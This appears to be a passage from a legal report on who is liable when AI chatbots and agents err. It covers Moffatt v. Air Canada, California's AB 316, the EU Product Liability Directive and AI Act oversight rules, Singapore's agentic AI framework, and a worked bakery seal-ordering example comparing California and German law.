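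Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, a form of negligence in which someone relies on a careless false statement. The airline owed its customer a duty of care, and in his view it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada pointed out that the correct policy was one click away. Rivers replied that customers have no reason to trust one part of a website more than another or to check them against each other.

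The airline also relied on its contract terms but did not submit them, so that defence failed for lack of evidence. Rivers awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. (The two fares he lists add up to $10 more than the total he used, so Moffatt seems to have been slightly underpaid.)

Lawyers cite this case more often than its authority justifies. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision, and the legal scholar Steve Hedley, in a message to colleagues headed *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), called the analysis rather superficial. The airline submitted no evidence about how it had built or tested the chatbot, so Rivers did not examine this. A company might do better if it could prove careful testing or produce a contract term that clearly covered the point. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes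 the decision as a small step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools, which seems right. Few lawyers would have been surprised by its main point, that a company is responsible for the software it puts in front of customers.

### Rulings on software that acted

Courts have already considered automated actions by software simpler than today's agents. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a trading program had sold one cryptocurrency for another at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on the Quoine trading platform. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. Singapore's Court of Appeal held that Quoine had no right to cancel them under its contract.

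Quoine argued that the trades were a mistake that the other side must have recognised. But no person on the other side had known about the trades at the time, so the judges asked what the programmer had known when he wrote the program. This approach worked because the program always did the same thing in the same circumstances. Nobody writes a language model's individual decisions in advance, so a court would probably have to consider what someone else knew, such as the person who set the agent's task or approved the purchase.

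In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected job applicant sued Workday, whose software screens applications for employers. A US federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that the claim could proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent under anti-discrimination law. In May 2025 she preliminarily allowed other older applicants to join the age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether Workday was liable. The "agent" here was Workday itself, so the judge did not treat software as a legal person.

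Neither dispute concerned a language model that chose its own steps, so both are a poor guide to how a court would divide responsibility between the model's deployer and the person who approved its actions. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, no court has yet ruled on that question. The law is changing quickly, so a deployer facing a claim should have a lawyer check for newer rulings.

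### New rules and their status

Lawmakers have meanwhile written rules that bear on these questions. Some of them are not yet in force, and one is only advice.

| Rule | Subject | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | A defence that blames the AI | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Harm to people from defective products, including software | Due to apply from 9 December 2026, but some countries are late |
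| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Human oversight of high-risk AI systems | Postponed to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | How organisations should deploy agents | Guidance, updated in May 2026 |

### California's AB 316

California's AB 316 prevents a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm, so it covers deployers as well as developers. The statute's definition of AI, given in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, is broad enough to include software much older than language models. In a Californian court, an airline could not use the defence that Rivers attributed to Air Canada.

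The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026) shows that defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The claimant still has to prove the case. If an agent deletes a customer's records, the deployer can't argue in its defense that the agent decided to do so, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion or that the cloud provider was partly to blame.

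The permitted argument about foreseeability is close to the forbidden one, so courts will have to distinguish them. The permitted argument will also become harder to make, because after the widely reported loss of PocketOS's database, a company that leaves a powerful token where an agent can access it will struggle to convince a judge that it could not have foreseen the result.

### Defective software in the European Union

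The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and expressly treats software as a product. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) cites a recital that counts the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Only natural persons can claim under the directive. They can recover for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property or loss of data, except for property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. The directive does not cover purely financial loss. PocketOS could not have used it to recover the cost of its lost database, but a private person whose agent destroyed family photos might have a claim. That person would have to show that the software lacked the safety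 people are entitled to expect, not just that the agent made a mistake.

Two procedural rules help claimants who can't inspect the software. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), courts can order a company to disclose evidence in an understandable form. They can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove. A developer can't use its standard terms to exclude or limit this liability towards the injured person, so the liability caps that bind business customers don't apply.

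Deployers should check whether they have become manufacturers themselves, because a person who sells an app written by an agent is its manufacturer. Januschewsky (2026), the author of *Neue Produkthaftung*, works in communications in Austria, builds his own tools with Claude Code and plans to release an email app for outside testing in mid-December. He warns that anyone who offers software commercially can be liable under the new product liability rules, including for faulty updates or missing security updates while they still control the software.

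The new rules cover products that come onto the market after 8 December 2026. They bind companies only through national law, and by late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had completed theirs, according to Reed Smith. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), and it takes effect on 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). Austria had no government bill in parliament on 4 December. Until Austria passes a law, claimants there must rely on the older one, which courts should interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

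### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act mainly aims to prevent harm, and authorities enforce it with fines and orders. People seeking compensation normally have to use national law on contract or fault, which the Product Liability Directive also leaves in place. Still, the Act contains the most detailed legal description of human oversight, and a court could use it to judge what a careful company would do.

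The EU AI Act's oversight duties cover only high-risk systems. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with high-risk systems that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. An agent that buys office supplies would normally not be high-risk. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* points out that adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category, because the reviewer does not change what the system is for.

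General-purpose agents are harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system as high-risk if its provider markets it for almost any use without consistently excluding high-risk ones. A deployer can also take on the provider's duties by changing a system's intended purpose, for example when an employer uses an agent sold for office correspondence to rank job applicants. The guidelines are a draft and would not bind courts even in final form.

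Article 14 is about design. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on its output too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
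- stop the system safely.

Oversight measures have to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must usually separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend it if it appears to present a risk. An employer must tell workers before using such a system in the workplace.

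These requirements come close to the four conditions for oversight that Passi and Singh proposed. According to the IAPP article, naming an overseer on an organisational chart is not proof of oversight. The Act sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. A company could train its reviewers, give them a stop button and keep good logs, and still have reviewers who miss most dangerous actions. Whether that would count as "effective" is a question for future guidelines and, ultimately, the courts.

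The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both articles from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did so because standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by those dates will mostly be exempt until their design changes significantly. Every company that uses AI, whatever the risk, must already take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. The Omnibus softened this duty too, and companies do not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

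### Singapore's framework

Singapore has chosen advice instead of new duties. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from MDDI, the ministry responsible for digital policy, describes the framework of 22 January as guidance for organisations. The framework recommends deciding in advance when an agent needs a person's approval. According to Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*, the May update also covers automation bias and keeps the principle that humans are ultimately accountable.

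Nobody can sue a company merely for ignoring the framework, but a claimant in a negligence case might use it to show what precautions were known and practical when the agent caused the loss. The principle that "humans are accountable" does not establish which person or company has to pay for the loss.

### Whether an approval shifts liability

A company normally remains liable for an agent's error even if an employee approved the action. The employee was doing the company's work, so the company is liable to outsiders for a careless approval as it would be for any other careless act. The approval may even weaken the company's position, because the company can hardly argue that the agent acted without permission.

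The employee could in principle be liable as well, but employment law limits how much of the loss they bear. California generally requires employers to reimburse employees for losses that result directly from doing their jobs. German labour courts do not hold employees liable for slight negligence, and they divide the loss between employer and employee for ordinary negligence. For gross negligence, such as approving a large payment without looking at it, the employee may have to pay most or all of the loss. Freelancers and private users have no such protection, because they both deploy the agent and approve its actions.

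An approval has more effect between a deployer and a developer. AB 316 allows evidence of other people's fault, so a developer could argue that the deployer's employee saw the request and approved it. The deployer could reply that the prompt hid the danger, which is one more reason to keep a record of exactly what the prompt displayed. Under the EU directive, a court can reduce the compensation if the injured person carelessly approved the action, but the manufacturer still owes the injured person the full amount if somebody else did.

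Approval can also be evidence of reasonable care, but its value depends on the conditions in which the person gave it. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* predicts that how closely overseers followed the system's instructions will matter after an accident. A claimant's lawyer could also cite published experiments showing how many dangerous commands people approve. Given those results, a company that relies on permission prompts alone for serious actions will find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care.

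### One wrong order in two legal systems

Suppose a parts dealer agrees to supply a bakery with heat-resistant seals for its oven. The dealer's purchasing agent orders similar seals that are unsuitable for high temperatures. An employee approves the order from a prompt that lists the supplier, part number and price, but not the temperature rating. The bakery's fitter discovers the mistake when the oven is already dismantled. The seals cost $600, and the bakery loses $12,000 in profit while it is closed. The dealer's contract with the bakery does not limit damages.

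In California, the bakery has a contract claim because the dealer delivered the wrong goods, however carefully the dealer chose or supervised its agent. The bakery can recover its lost profit if the dealer had reason to know, when they made the contract, that the oven would stand idle without the right seals, and if the bakery could not reasonably have prevented the loss. The employee's approval does not affect this claim. AB 316 hardly matters, because blaming the AI would not be a defense to this claim even without that law.

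In Germany, the bakery can demand the correct seals regardless of fault, but it gets damages for the closure only if the dealer was at fault. The law presumes fault, so the dealer has to prove it was careful. The employee's approval would probably hurt the dealer. If the rating was on the screen and the employee overlooked it, the dealer is responsible for that carelessness. If the rating was not on the screen, the dealer set up a check that could not work. A bakery that counts as a merchant also has to inspect deliveries promptly and report defects, or it can lose its claim.

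The dealer is still bound by its order to the supplier, which delivered what the agent requested. German law lets a buyer cancel an order for some kinds of mistake, such as a software fault that changes a number in transmission, but the buyer must then compensate the seller for losses from relying on the order. The agent's choice of an unsuitable part was a poor decision, which is probably not a mistake of that kind. In California, a buyer who alone was mistaken can generally cancel only if enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair, which is unlikely for $600 worth of seals.

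| Question | California | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Does the bakery have to prove that the dealer was careless? | No | No, but the dealer can avoid damages by proving it was careful |
| Does the employee's approval protect the dealer? | No | Probably not, and a careless approval counts against it |
| Can the bakery recover from the agent's developer? | Unlikely, because the loss is purely financial | Unlikely, for the same reason |
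| Can the dealer cancel its order with the supplier? | Probably not | Probably not |

The dealer therefore has to pay the bakery in both places, though in Germany it can avoid paying if it proves that it took proper care. The dealer's claim against the developer depends on their contract and may be worth very little.

If the fitter had noticed nothing and escaping steam had burned a baker, the loss would no longer be purely financial, so that obstacle to a claim would disappear. The baker could sue the dealer for negligence in California or Germany, and in California AB 316 would stop the dealer from using the agent's autonomy as a defence. A product liability claim in Germany would be harder because the seals worked as their maker described. The baker would have to show that the purchasing software was defective and that the defect caused the burn.
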